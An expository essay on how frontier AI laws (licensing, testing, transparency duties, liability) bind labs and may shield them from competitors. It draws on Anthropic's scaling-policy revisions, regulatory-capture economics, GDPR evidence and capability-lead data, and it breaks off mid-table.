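# Licensing, mandatory testing, transparency and liability: how far each binds a frontier AI lab and how far it protects the lab from competitors

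## The four kinds of rule, and why a lab would ask for one

Frontier AI regulation means the laws and proposed laws aimed at companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. These companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are known as frontier labs. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual case for treating such models differently from other software. A model can turn out to have dangerous abilities that nobody predicted, its developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing it after release, and other groups can copy or steal it quickly. The paper, partly written by staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, concludes that industry self-regulation would probably not be enough.

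Several labs have since asked governments for rules. In December 2026 the Associated Press reported that industry leaders were among those urging the US Congress to act (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*). Critics answer that the rules the labs ask for would mainly hold back smaller competitors. The strength of that criticism depends a good deal on the rule, because "regulation" covers at least four different demands on a company.

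### Permission, testing, telling, paying

Under **licensing**, a company must get permission before it acts. A drug manufacturer, for example, may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has seen the test results and approved it. For AI, a government agency would decide whether a lab may release a model or, in a stronger version, whether it may train the model at all. Anderljung and colleagues saw some reason for the stronger version, since thieves can take a model before its release and labs often use new models internally first. The agency enforces the rule by refusing or revoking the licence, so licensing applies before any harm occurs, and the lab cannot proceed if the agency does nothing. The US government has avoided licensing AI. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for labs to share models with federal evaluators and, according to a Hoover Institution paper, explicitly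 bars any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing.

**Mandatory testing** requires a company to let someone examine its models or its safety practices. It resembles a financial audit in that the auditor can't stop the company from trading, but a bad report has consequences. In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which requires labs to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) notes that no other US jurisdiction requires this. Other proposals would have outsiders test the models themselves for dangerous abilities. Either kind of examination can catch a problem before it does damage, though a lab that does badly may still be free to release its model. The state enforces the duty, usually relying on private auditors to do the work.

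A **transparency duty** requires a company to tell the public or the government what it is doing, without requiring it to reach any set level of safety. Listed companies, for example, must publish their accounts. The main American example for AI is California's SB 53. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the law requires the labs it covers to publish a safety framework, post a report before offering a new model to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency services office, and report critical safety incidents. Under New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, a new state office will oversee the labs, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

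**Liability** makes a company pay for harm it has caused. Courts enforce it, usually only after an injured person sues, but a company that expects to pay has a reason to take care beforehand. Under negligence liability a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. The EU's new Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability, and *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), published by Legal 500, explains that the directive treats software as a product and providers of AI systems as manufacturers. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), the claimant must still prove that there was a defect and that it caused the damage. Lawmakers can weaken liability by protecting firms that meet stated conditions (a safe harbour), capping what a firm must pay, or promising that the government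 will pay in its place (an indemnity).

Actual bills mix these instruments. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives in 2026, combines incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That power can stop the same things a licensing agency can, but the lab may go ahead until an official objects.

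### Why a lab would want a law

Labs have so far governed themselves largely by published promises, the best known of which is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic issued it in September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments that required stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. Anthropic backed these by promising to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

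On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that pledge. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". The danger to society depends on what every developer does, but the old policy had required Anthropic to make its own models acceptably safe regardless of what the others did. If one company paused while the rest carried on, Anthropic argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

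The announcement by Anthropic (2026) that accompanied the policy added other reasons:

- The capability thresholds had proved hard to read. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that it was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, which gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models arrive before studies of that kind finish.
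- The political climate had turned against regulation, and federal action on safety had moved slowly.
- Some safeguards that later models would need were probably beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which judged the highest of its security standards "currently not possible".

Anthropic wrote that it could have made compliance easy by defining the later safeguards loosely, but that it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

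The ambiguous tests and the lack of government help partly explain why the old promise was hard to keep, but only the collective action argument implies that keeping it would do harm. That argument depends on a forecast that rivals would not slow down too. A company that found the pledge commercially inconvenient could have made the same argument, so readers cannot determine the motive from the text alone.

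Anthropic has kept part of the pause. It still promises to delay a "highly capable" model (for now, one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one year) in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and this promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies if several labs are at a similar stage and some of them are careless. An April 2026 revision clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which adds no obligation.

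The earlier pledge was also less firm than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Under the 2026 text, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and Anthropic's board approves them after consulting a trust that is part of the company's governance. Anthropic published eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. Some changes added scrutiny, but the company made all of them itself.

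Unlike the pledge, a law could serve as what economists call a commitment device, an arrangement that makes it harder to go back on one's own plan, because a company's board cannot repeal it. A law also binds competitors, which a company's own policy does not.

A toy example with invented numbers shows why that second property matters. Two labs each choose whether to spend three extra months on safety work before a release. If both wait, each earns 3. If both rush, each earns 2, because accidents become likelier and damage the whole industry. If only one waits, it earns 1 and the other earns 4. Rushing earns more whatever the other lab does (4 instead of 3 if the other waits, 2 instead of 1 if it rushes), so both rush and earn 2. Now suppose the law fines a lab 2 for rushing. Rushing then earns 2 instead of 3 if the other lab waits, and 0 instead of 1 if it rushes, so both wait and earn 3.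 Each lab earns more with the law than without it, and would have a selfish reason to ask for it.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no single company could slow down without some involvement from regulators.

Still, the kind of law matters, because a duty to publish a safety policy does not fix what the policy promises. California's SB 53 had been in force since January 2026 when Anthropic withdrew its pledge the following month. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and gives government bodies the means to check their claims. Anthropic's proposal for the industry goes further than disclosure. It suggests that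 third parties should decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

### Two readings of an endorsement

A lab may endorse a rule because it wants to take precautions, would lose too much by taking them alone, and hopes to bind itself and its rivals together. The toy example describes that lab, but it assumes that waiting hurts both labs equally. If waiting does little harm to a rich lab but ruins a poor one, the same fine may rid the rich lab of competitors, so a lab may also endorse a rule for protection. People have suspected labs of this at least since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in 2023. *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute HAI, warned that licensing could disproportionately burden developers with fewer resources and concentrate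 market power in a few well-resourced companies. It said many of the same concerns applied to registration, disclosure and auditing.

Both readings can be true of one rule. A legally required annual audit that costs roughly the same for every lab may force the largest lab to fix things it would have left alone, while taking a far larger share of a small competitor's budget. A rule's binding effect is how much it costs a lab or changes what the lab does, compared with what the lab would have done anyway. Its shielding effect is how much it protects the lab by burdening rivals more. A strong and lasting shielding effect results in entrenchment, meaning that established firms (incumbents) stay safe from those trying to enter the market or catch up (entrants). Lawmakers can limit entrenchment with a coverage threshold that exempts smaller companies. New York, for example, covers only developers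 with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic, in its own text, asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens.

Motives may be mixed too, and outsiders cannot see them, but they can examine how much a rule would bind the lab that supports it. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow, so a lab appears to give up almost nothing by supporting it. But the law could still bind the lab later, because a lab's practices can change within a month, as Anthropic's pledge did. Had a statute contained the 2023 pledge, it would have constrained Anthropic very little while the company meant to keep its word, and would have begun to bind on the day the company wanted to abandon the pledge.

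### The laws in December 2026

No US federal statute governed frontier AI safety in December 2026. The states had moved first, and Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* summarises what they adopted. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and requires providers of frontier models to report serious incidents, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains. The Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, will apply later, on dates given in Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*.

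| Law | Main instrument | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Transparency | In force since January 2026 | The Paypers |
| New York, RAISE Act | Transparency | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | The Paypers |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Transparency and audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Tam and The Paypers |
| Connecticut | Internal risk reporting, whistleblower protection | Adopted | Tam |
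| EU AI Act | Duties that vary with risk | In force since August 2024; high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | Mondaq |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Strict liability | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Eversheds Sutherland |

At the federal level, the companies had signed only a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. Congress had several bills before it, but the Associated Press found no agreement on whether a federal law should override state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

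## How a rule can cost a firm money and still protect it

A company that asks for a rule it will have to pay for may still be acting in its own interest, because its profit depends on its competitors' costs as well as its own. If a rule costs a firm $1 per customer and its rival $3, the rival has to charge more or serve fewer people, and the firm may end up more profitable than before.

### Industries that ask for regulation

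The best-known case for suspicion of regulation comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually get the regulation they want and that it works mainly for their benefit. He asked why the powerful US oil industry had import restrictions rather than a cash subsidy. By his figures, the restrictions cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, while refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. His answer was that a subsidy attracts newcomers, and the firms that lobbied for it would have to share it with them. A restriction on entry avoids this problem. An industry would prefer the cash only if newcomers found it hard to get in anyway.

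He therefore predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed one new major carrier since its creation in 1938. The federal agency that insures bank deposits had used its power over new banks to cut entry into banking by 60%. Producers can win such favours because they are few and well organised, while consumers are many and poorly informed. ProMarket (2021) traces this argument to the economist Mancur Olson.

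The truck limits that Stigler studied are closer to a safety rule. By the early 1930s every US state limited the size and weight of trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Stigler compared limits across the states and found that they were looser where railways mostly carried goods over long distances, since trucks were little threat there. They were also looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were better. A government that only wanted to protect its highways would also allow heavier trucks on better roads, although Stigler noted that the causation could run the other way. The railways' interests shaped the limits, but they were not the only influence.

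People now call this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry deliberately turns regulation from the public interest to its own. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase does not appear in Stigler's article. Another ProMarket essay lists five weaknesses in the article, starting with overclaiming. The economist Sam Peltzman offers a milder version, in which a rule can protect incumbents without anyone having captured it (summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). He argues that even rules that do more good than harm can favour large firms, because large firms cope more easily with the paperwork. His examples are drug approval and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, after which many small American banks disappeared.

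Stigler also saw limits to what the largest firms could get, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import scheme, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, compared with 3.8% for the largest.

### When higher costs raise profits

Stigler explained why firms want protection, but not when a costly rule provides it. Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked that out in *Raising Rivals' Costs* for a market with one large firm and many small ones. The large firm sets the price. The small firms accept it and keep producing until one more unit would cost them as much as it sells for. The large firm supplies the rest of what customers want at that price.

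Now suppose a rule raises the small firms' costs. At the old price they produce less, so there is a shortage. If the large firm keeps its own output the same, the price has to rise until the shortage is gone, partly because customers buy less and partly because the higher price brings back some of the small firms' output. In symbols:

price rise = m / (1 + d / (s × (1 − k)))

Here *m* is the increase in a small firm's cost of making one more unit, and *k* is the large firm's market share. When the price rises by 1%, *d* is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases, and *s* is the percentage by which small firms expand. The large firm gains whenever the price rises by more than its own average cost.

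If a large firm has 60% of the market, *d* is 1 and *s* is 2, a rule that costs the small firms $1 a unit raises the price by $1 / 2.25, or about 44 cents. The large firm profits from the rule as long as its own costs rise by less than 44 cents a unit. If customers hardly respond to price, the price rises by almost the whole dollar. But if the firm has 90% of the market, with *d* at 1 and *s* at 2, the price rises by only about 17 cents, because rivals that supply so little can't affect it much. A firm that already dominates its market therefore has less to gain from this strategy than one with sizeable competitors.

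Salop and Scheffman compared raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive others out. Raising rivals' costs requires no initial loss and is profitable even if the rivals survive. They gave the example of a mandatory product standard, which might exclude competitors while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

The chemical company DuPont gained from a ban on its own product. It was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and aerosols, but its patents on them had expired and margins had become thin. In 1988, after new evidence that CFCs damage the ozone layer, DuPont volunteered to stop making them by 1999. Two years later, governments tightened the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone, to phase out production by 2000. DuPont was well ahead in developing substitutes and gained more than any other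 company, according to Thomas Lyon in the magazine *Regulation* (2003). But Lyon thought that the benefit to the environment probably outweighed any loss of competition, and that DuPont had influenced governments by showing that they could phase out CFCs at modest cost. Urpelainen's *Frontrunners and Laggards* models this kind of signalling, in which firms act voluntarily to bring about rules that keep others out, and finds that society does not always lose.

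### Why fixed costs work differently

Salop and Scheffman's formula concerns costs that rise with each unit sold. Much of the cost of a safety rule is fixed, meaning it stays the same however much the firm sells. A lab writes one safety framework whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. Such a cost does not make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so it gives firms no direct reason to raise their prices. It matters when it determines whether a firm stays in the market.

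Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, showed that a firm can profit from a rule that raises its rivals' fixed costs, even if the rule costs the firm as much as its rivals, or more. Suppose a firm alone in a market would earn $36 million a year before fixed costs, two firms would earn $16 million each, and three would earn $9 million each. (The numbers are invented, but their proportions come from a standard textbook model.) With fixed costs of $10 million, the market has room for two firms, each of which keeps $6 million. Now a rule adds $7 million to everyone's fixed costs. If both firms stay, each loses $1 million, so one leaves and the other keeps $19 million. The survivor pays the full cost of the rule but more than triples its profit. Even if the rule had cost the survivor $19 million instead of $7 million, it would still earn $1 million more than before the rule.

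This protection depends on a rival leaving or a newcomer deciding not to enter. If the rule had added only $5 million in costs, both firms would have stayed and each would have kept $1 million instead of $6 million, so neither would have had a selfish reason to support it. The model also needs a way to determine which of two identical firms leaves. Hviid and Olczak reasoned that a firm would not push for higher costs unless it meant to stay, and that its rivals would realise this. In practice, it probably matters more which firm has the money to wait for the other to leave.

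### The burden as a share of revenue

The binding effect of a rule depends on the firm's own burden, and the shielding effect on how much heavier the burden is for its rivals. To compare firms of different sizes, it helps to express the burden as a share of annual revenue:

burden = fixed cost / revenue + proportional cost + expected damages / revenue

The proportional cost is already a share of revenue. One example is the cost of checking users' requests for dangerous content, which grows with the number of requests. Expected yearly damages are the chance that the firm causes harm in a given year multiplied by what it would then pay, which cannot be more than its assets.

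The examples from here on use two invented firms. Firm A has $40 billion in annual revenue and more than $10 billion in assets. Firm B has $600 million in annual revenue and $2 billion in assets. The table shows what each would pay per year under some invented rules.

| Invented rule | Firm A pays | Share of A's revenue | Firm B pays | Share of B's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of $10 million | $10 million | 0.025% | $10 million | 1.67% |
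| Proportional cost of 1% | $400 million | 1% | $6 million | 1% |
| Both together | $410 million | 1.025% | $16 million | 2.67% |

The proportional cost takes the same share from both firms, so the difference in their shares comes entirely from the fixed cost. Under the two rules together, A pays over 25 times as many dollars as B, but its share is about 40% of B's. The law could therefore cost A $410 million a year and still strengthen its position against B.

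Liability for damages can favour either firm, depending on whether the risk of harm grows with revenue. Suppose each firm has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 billion of harm, regardless of how many people use its models. A's expected payment is $50 million a year, or 0.125% of its revenue. B could pay at most $2 billion, so its expected payment is $20 million, or 3.33% of its revenue. Here liability acts much like a fixed cost and favours A. But if the chance of harm is proportional to revenue, B's chance is about 67 times smaller than A's, and its expected payment falls to 0.05% of revenue, below A's 0.125%. Liability then favours B, partly because B could not pay for all the harm it might do.

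A large ratio between the two burdens does not by itself prove that a rule shields A. The $10 million rule takes 67 times as large a share of B's revenue as of A's, but it amounts to only 0.5% of B's assets, and few companies of that size would close over it. A fixed cost of $300 million could drive B out, since it would take half of B's revenue and only 0.75% of A's. Whether any firm leaves depends on the size of the fixed cost, as in Hviid and Olczak's model, so critics who call a rule a barrier need to estimate that size as well as point out that the cost is the same for everyone.

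The cost should also exclude what a firm already spends on the things the rule requires. If A runs a $9 million audit programme voluntarily and B has none, the $10 million rule costs A $1 million and B the full $10 million. DuPont was in A's position because it had done much of the work on its substitutes before the rule came in.

### What the formula leaves out

A rule that forbids a release can bind a firm tightly even if compliance costs little. Suppose A spends $10 million on an application and the regulator takes three months longer than expected. If the new model would have brought in $4 billion a year, the delay costs A about $1 billion in lost sales, a hundred times what it spent on the application. A refusal would cost even more, and A could not overcome it by spending more. The rule may also shield A from B if B has only one product and cannot survive the wait. The formula would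 include neither A's losses nor this protection.

Some rivals may be exempt. A rule with New York's revenue threshold would apply to A and B but not to a company earning $450 million, so it would protect A against B but not against smaller entrants. A company that grew past $500 million would also owe $10 million, or 2% of its revenue, once it crossed the threshold. That might discourage a few companies from growing past it, although a firm that expects to double its revenue within a year has little reason to care. The small refiners' generous quotas suggest that politicians often find such exemptions attractive.

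A rule can also raise demand by making customers trust the product. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people, the American chemical industry found that the public trusted it about as little as tobacco and nuclear power. It responded with Responsible Care, a private safety programme that every member of its trade association had to join. Lyon relates that part of the programme's purpose was to prevent legislation. Organic food producers instead spent years persuading the US government to define "organic" in law, and Lyon reports that their trade association expected the official seal to bring rapid growth. In Salop and Scheffman's model, too, customers can be better off even at a higher price if a rule raises demand enough.

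Trust also complicates the comparison between firms. An official seal might help B more than A, because customers who have never heard of B learn that it meets the same standard. On the other hand, if one careless company can ruin the whole industry's reputation, A has the most sales to lose and a good reason to want every firm regulated. A rule that raises demand can therefore cover its own cost without driving any firm out of the market.

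### Evidence from compliance costs

Firms with around 500 employees spent the largest share of their wage bill on complying with rules, according to *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023). Their share was 47% higher than that of the smallest firms and 18% higher than that of the largest. If compliance costs were mostly fixed, the smallest firms would have had the highest share. By the paper's most conservative measure, the average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance. The estimates combine ratings of how closely 19,636 job tasks relate to regulation with government data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014.

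The researchers attributed the rise up to 500 employees largely to exemptions for small businesses, and the decline after that to economies of scale, since large firms can assign compliance to specialists. They found no sign that the pattern arose because inspectors treated firms of different sizes differently.

The 18% gap is small. If compliance costs were entirely fixed, a firm with ten times as many employees would spend a tenth as large a share on compliance, but the largest firms spent only about 15% less than the mid-sized ones. Across the American economy, most compliance work seems to grow with the size of the company. This is some evidence against the view that regulation in general crushes small competitors, but the study looked at existing firms and did not separately measure the one-off cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system that a new entrant would face.

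Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators began to enforce in May 2018, imposes a mixture of costs. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for processing personal data. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) found that European firms cut the data they stored by 26% relative to similar American firms. It estimated that the law was equivalent to a 22% rise in the price of data, a cost that grows with the amount of data a firm uses, but raised total production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%. Surveys cited in the paper, according to ITPro's *GDPR costs are forcing firms to rethink data strategies*, put the cost of compliance between $1.7 million for small and medium-sized firms and $70 million for large ones. If B paid the lowest of these amounts and A the highest, compliance would cost B 0.28% of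 its revenue and A 0.175%, a much smaller gap than a purely fixed cost would produce.

### Did the GDPR help the largest firms?

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. Throughout 2018 they scanned more than 27,000 popular websites, appearing as a visitor from France, and recorded which suppliers each site used. One week after enforcement of the GDPR began, sites were using about 15% fewer suppliers and had mostly kept the big ones. Market concentration rose 17%, from 146 to 171 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares and runs from near 0 (many tiny firms) to 10,000 (a monopoly).

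Google and Facebook accounted for the increase, and the index fell slightly when they were excluded. Of the sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competing one and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google's.

The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, when both the number of suppliers and the concentration index were back to their pre-May levels. Advertising, the category regulators criticised most, was still 6.3% more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues were cautious about these later figures because the industry was changing quickly anyway and they had no clean comparison group. Regulators did not fine anyone over these practices until the end of 2020, so websites may have realised they could return to their old suppliers without much risk.

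The burden formula would not have predicted this result from compliance costs alone. The websites chose which suppliers to drop, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that they may have kept the large ones because those seemed to offer a better product or less legal risk. A law can therefore favour an established firm by making customers cautious, even if complying costs every supplier the same share of revenue.

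*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (Miller, Skiera and Schmitt, 2024) followed 6,387 websites in 13 countries from about 11 months before enforcement to 19 months after it. It estimated how many visits each site would have had without the law by using visits the law did not cover, those by people outside the EU to sites outside the EU. Compared with that estimate, weekly visits to the average site were 4.88% lower after three months and 10.02% lower after eighteen. By then the smallest tenth of sites had lost 21.49% of their visits and the largest tenth 9.04%, but nearly a quarter of all sites were getting significantly more visits than they would have without the law.

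Miller and colleagues found little evidence that irritating consent banners were the main reason. They thought it more likely that the law had made it harder to find new visitors through targeted advertising, which matters less to well-known sites, and had made people more aware of how sites use their data. The losses deepened while regulators were taking their first enforcement actions. *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021), an earlier version of the study, found that the increase in concentration was greatest between three and nine months after the law took effect, though some of it remained after a year and a half. Both versions found that small sites lost more, but they leave some doubt about whether that disadvantage was growing or shrinking.

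*Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no large change in the distribution of tracking software across apps on the UK version of Google's app store. The market was already highly concentrated, but some small, specialised tracking companies had reached fairly high market shares. This may not contradict Johnson and colleagues, since a later comparison could easily miss a shift that largely disappeared within seven months.

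## Whether regulation would give frontier labs a barrier they lack

A lab gains more from a rule that holds back its rivals if those rivals could otherwise catch up easily. The best-known claim that they could comes from a leaked Google memo. Luke Sernau, a senior engineer there, circulated it among his colleagues in early April 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it a month later in the newsletter SemiAnalysis under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, noting that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. A moat, in business slang, is a lasting barrier that keeps competitors away.

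Sernau wanted Google to work with open-source developers and publish some of its smaller models, and he proposed no new laws. People who suspect labs' motives on regulation take his conclusion a step further. They think a company that can't stay ahead through technology has more reason to want a law that keeps others behind.

### What the memo got right and wrong

Someone leaked Meta's language model LLaMA in early March 2023. Within weeks, outside developers were improving it with low-rank adaptation, a technique that stores the changes to a model in a small add-on, made for about $100, instead of retraining the whole model. Sernau thought these developers were doing with $100 and a model of 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. When researchers at Berkeley showed people answers from one such model and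 from ChatGPT, people preferred the cheap model or had no preference more than half the time. Sernau concluded that customers would not pay for a restricted product if a free one was about as good. He also thought secrecy was hopeless, since Google's researchers regularly left for other companies.

But the $100 paid only for adapting a model that Meta had already trained at its own expense, so we can infer little from it about the cost of making a new one. Comparisons based on ordinary conversation can also hide large differences in ability on harder tasks. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a few weeks before the memo circulated at Google, and no other model overtook it for almost a year.

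### How long a lead lasts

The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models held the top score, for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days. Epoch counted any increase in the score as a change of leader, even if it was within the margin of error, so some models led for a little longer than these figures show.

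The typical lead of seven weeks is for a single model, though, and a lab can stay in first place by replacing its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini took first place in September 2024 and lost it 96 days later to OpenAI's o1, which kept it for another 98 days, so OpenAI led for more than six months without a break. In August 2025 its GPT-5 likewise replaced its own o3-pro in first place. Five of the six longest leads in Epoch's data belong to OpenAI. Its advantage therefore looks more persistent than one would expect from the seven-week median, but it is thin. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 against 161.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, far too small a difference to be meaningful.

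Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the competitors Sernau had in mind. To measure their lag, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day from January to late May 2026 and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model has to score higher outright. A similar calculation for January 2023 to October 2025 gave three months, so open models have not been closing the gap. The true gap may be larger than four months, because open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions and the leading labs sometimes hold back their best models.

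Followers also seem to need less computing power than the leaders did. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, about eight months after GPT-5, and the two models have almost the same score. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about a seventh as much computing power to train its model, although Epoch's figure for GPT-5 is speculative. If the estimate is roughly right, a lab would struggle to keep charging a high price for GPT-5's level of ability once a competitor had matched it at a much lower cost. The lab could still charge more for whatever the newest model does better, so Sernau's argument applies better to last year's abilities than to this year's.

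### The barriers labs already have

All this competition takes place within a small group. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier and that their systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 24 times as much computing power to train as GPT-4 had two years earlier, although the Grok 4 figure is again speculative.

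Data centres matter after training too. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first of a generation of models that do better on many tasks the longer they "think", which uses computing power every time a customer asks a question. A company with more data centres can therefore give better answers with the same model, or serve more customers at the same quality, and a start-up would not gain that advantage by copying the model.

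Revenue also helps established labs, because sales of one model help pay for the next, while a newcomer has to persuade investors to cover the whole cost. Customers can be slow to switch. After the GDPR came in, websites that dropped one of their advertising suppliers nearly always kept Google, and a hospital or bank choosing an AI supplier may be just as cautious. It is harder to judge how strong this caution is for AI, where developers can often switch a program to a different model with small changes to the code.

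A frontier lab has little protection from other frontier labs but is well protected from nearly everyone else. A law would add little protection against start-ups that can't afford to train a frontier model, but it could add more against a competitor that has the money and is a few months behind.

For that competitor, delay may matter more than the cost of compliance. If a rule delays every follower by three months but not the leader, a seven-week lead grows to about twenty weeks, whereas a rule that delays them all equally leaves the lead unchanged. A duty that costs money but causes no delay lengthens the lead only if it is expensive enough to take money or staff away from a follower's research.

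### Compliance costs and training costs

The surveys of GDPR compliance costs are only a rough guide to what a frontier safety law would cost, because the GDPR covers everything a company does with personal data. The table compares the surveys' lowest and highest figures, and the hypothetical $10 million rule from the last section, with three amounts that lawmakers or researchers have used to decide which AI developers a law should cover.

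| Cost of compliance | Share of a $100 million training run | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of $1 billion in research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.7 million | 1.7% | 0.34% | 0.17% |
| $10 million | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| $70 million | 70% | 14% | 7% |

Seventy million dollars would be a serious burden for a company whose largest expense was one $100 million training run. It's hard to see how a duty to publish a safety framework and report incidents could cost that much. A lab that cared only about money also wouldn't spend $70 million to avoid New York's fines, which are $3 million or less. An intensive audit could cost more than paperwork, particularly if the auditors needed weeks of help from the lab's engineers.

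On these figures, a law of this kind would keep challengers out only if it cost them several times the $10 million in the table or delayed them. Most of the laws passed so far probably do neither.

### Where the laws draw the line

Legislators have mainly based their coverage thresholds on revenue and the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it imposes its heaviest duties on those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act use the same revenue figure. The FRONTIER Act would use 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

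SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, at first set its threshold only by training computation, at 10^26 operations. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, critics objected that computing power would get cheaper until the threshold covered far more than frontier models, and legislators added a second condition, that the computing power used in training had cost at least $100 million. Suppose that a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million today and that the price of computing power halves every two years. Four years later the same run costs $25 million, and a duty that costs $10 million to meet has risen from a tenth of the cost of the run to two-fifths. A threshold set in operations can therefore spare small companies at first and burden them later, even if the law doesn't change.

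The legal threshold for a frontier model can change. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the European Commission may amend the EU's threshold as hardware and algorithms become more efficient, while SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. The think tank worries that legal definitions of a frontier model will diverge, and wants Congress to have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, write a definition based on dangerous abilities. Companies on both sides of a threshold will lobby whoever has the power to change it.

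For now, the compute thresholds sort models in ways that have little to do with how capable they are. The table uses Epoch's scores and its estimates of training compute. The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

| Model | Released | Estimated operations | Over the EU's 10^25? | Over 10^26? | Score |
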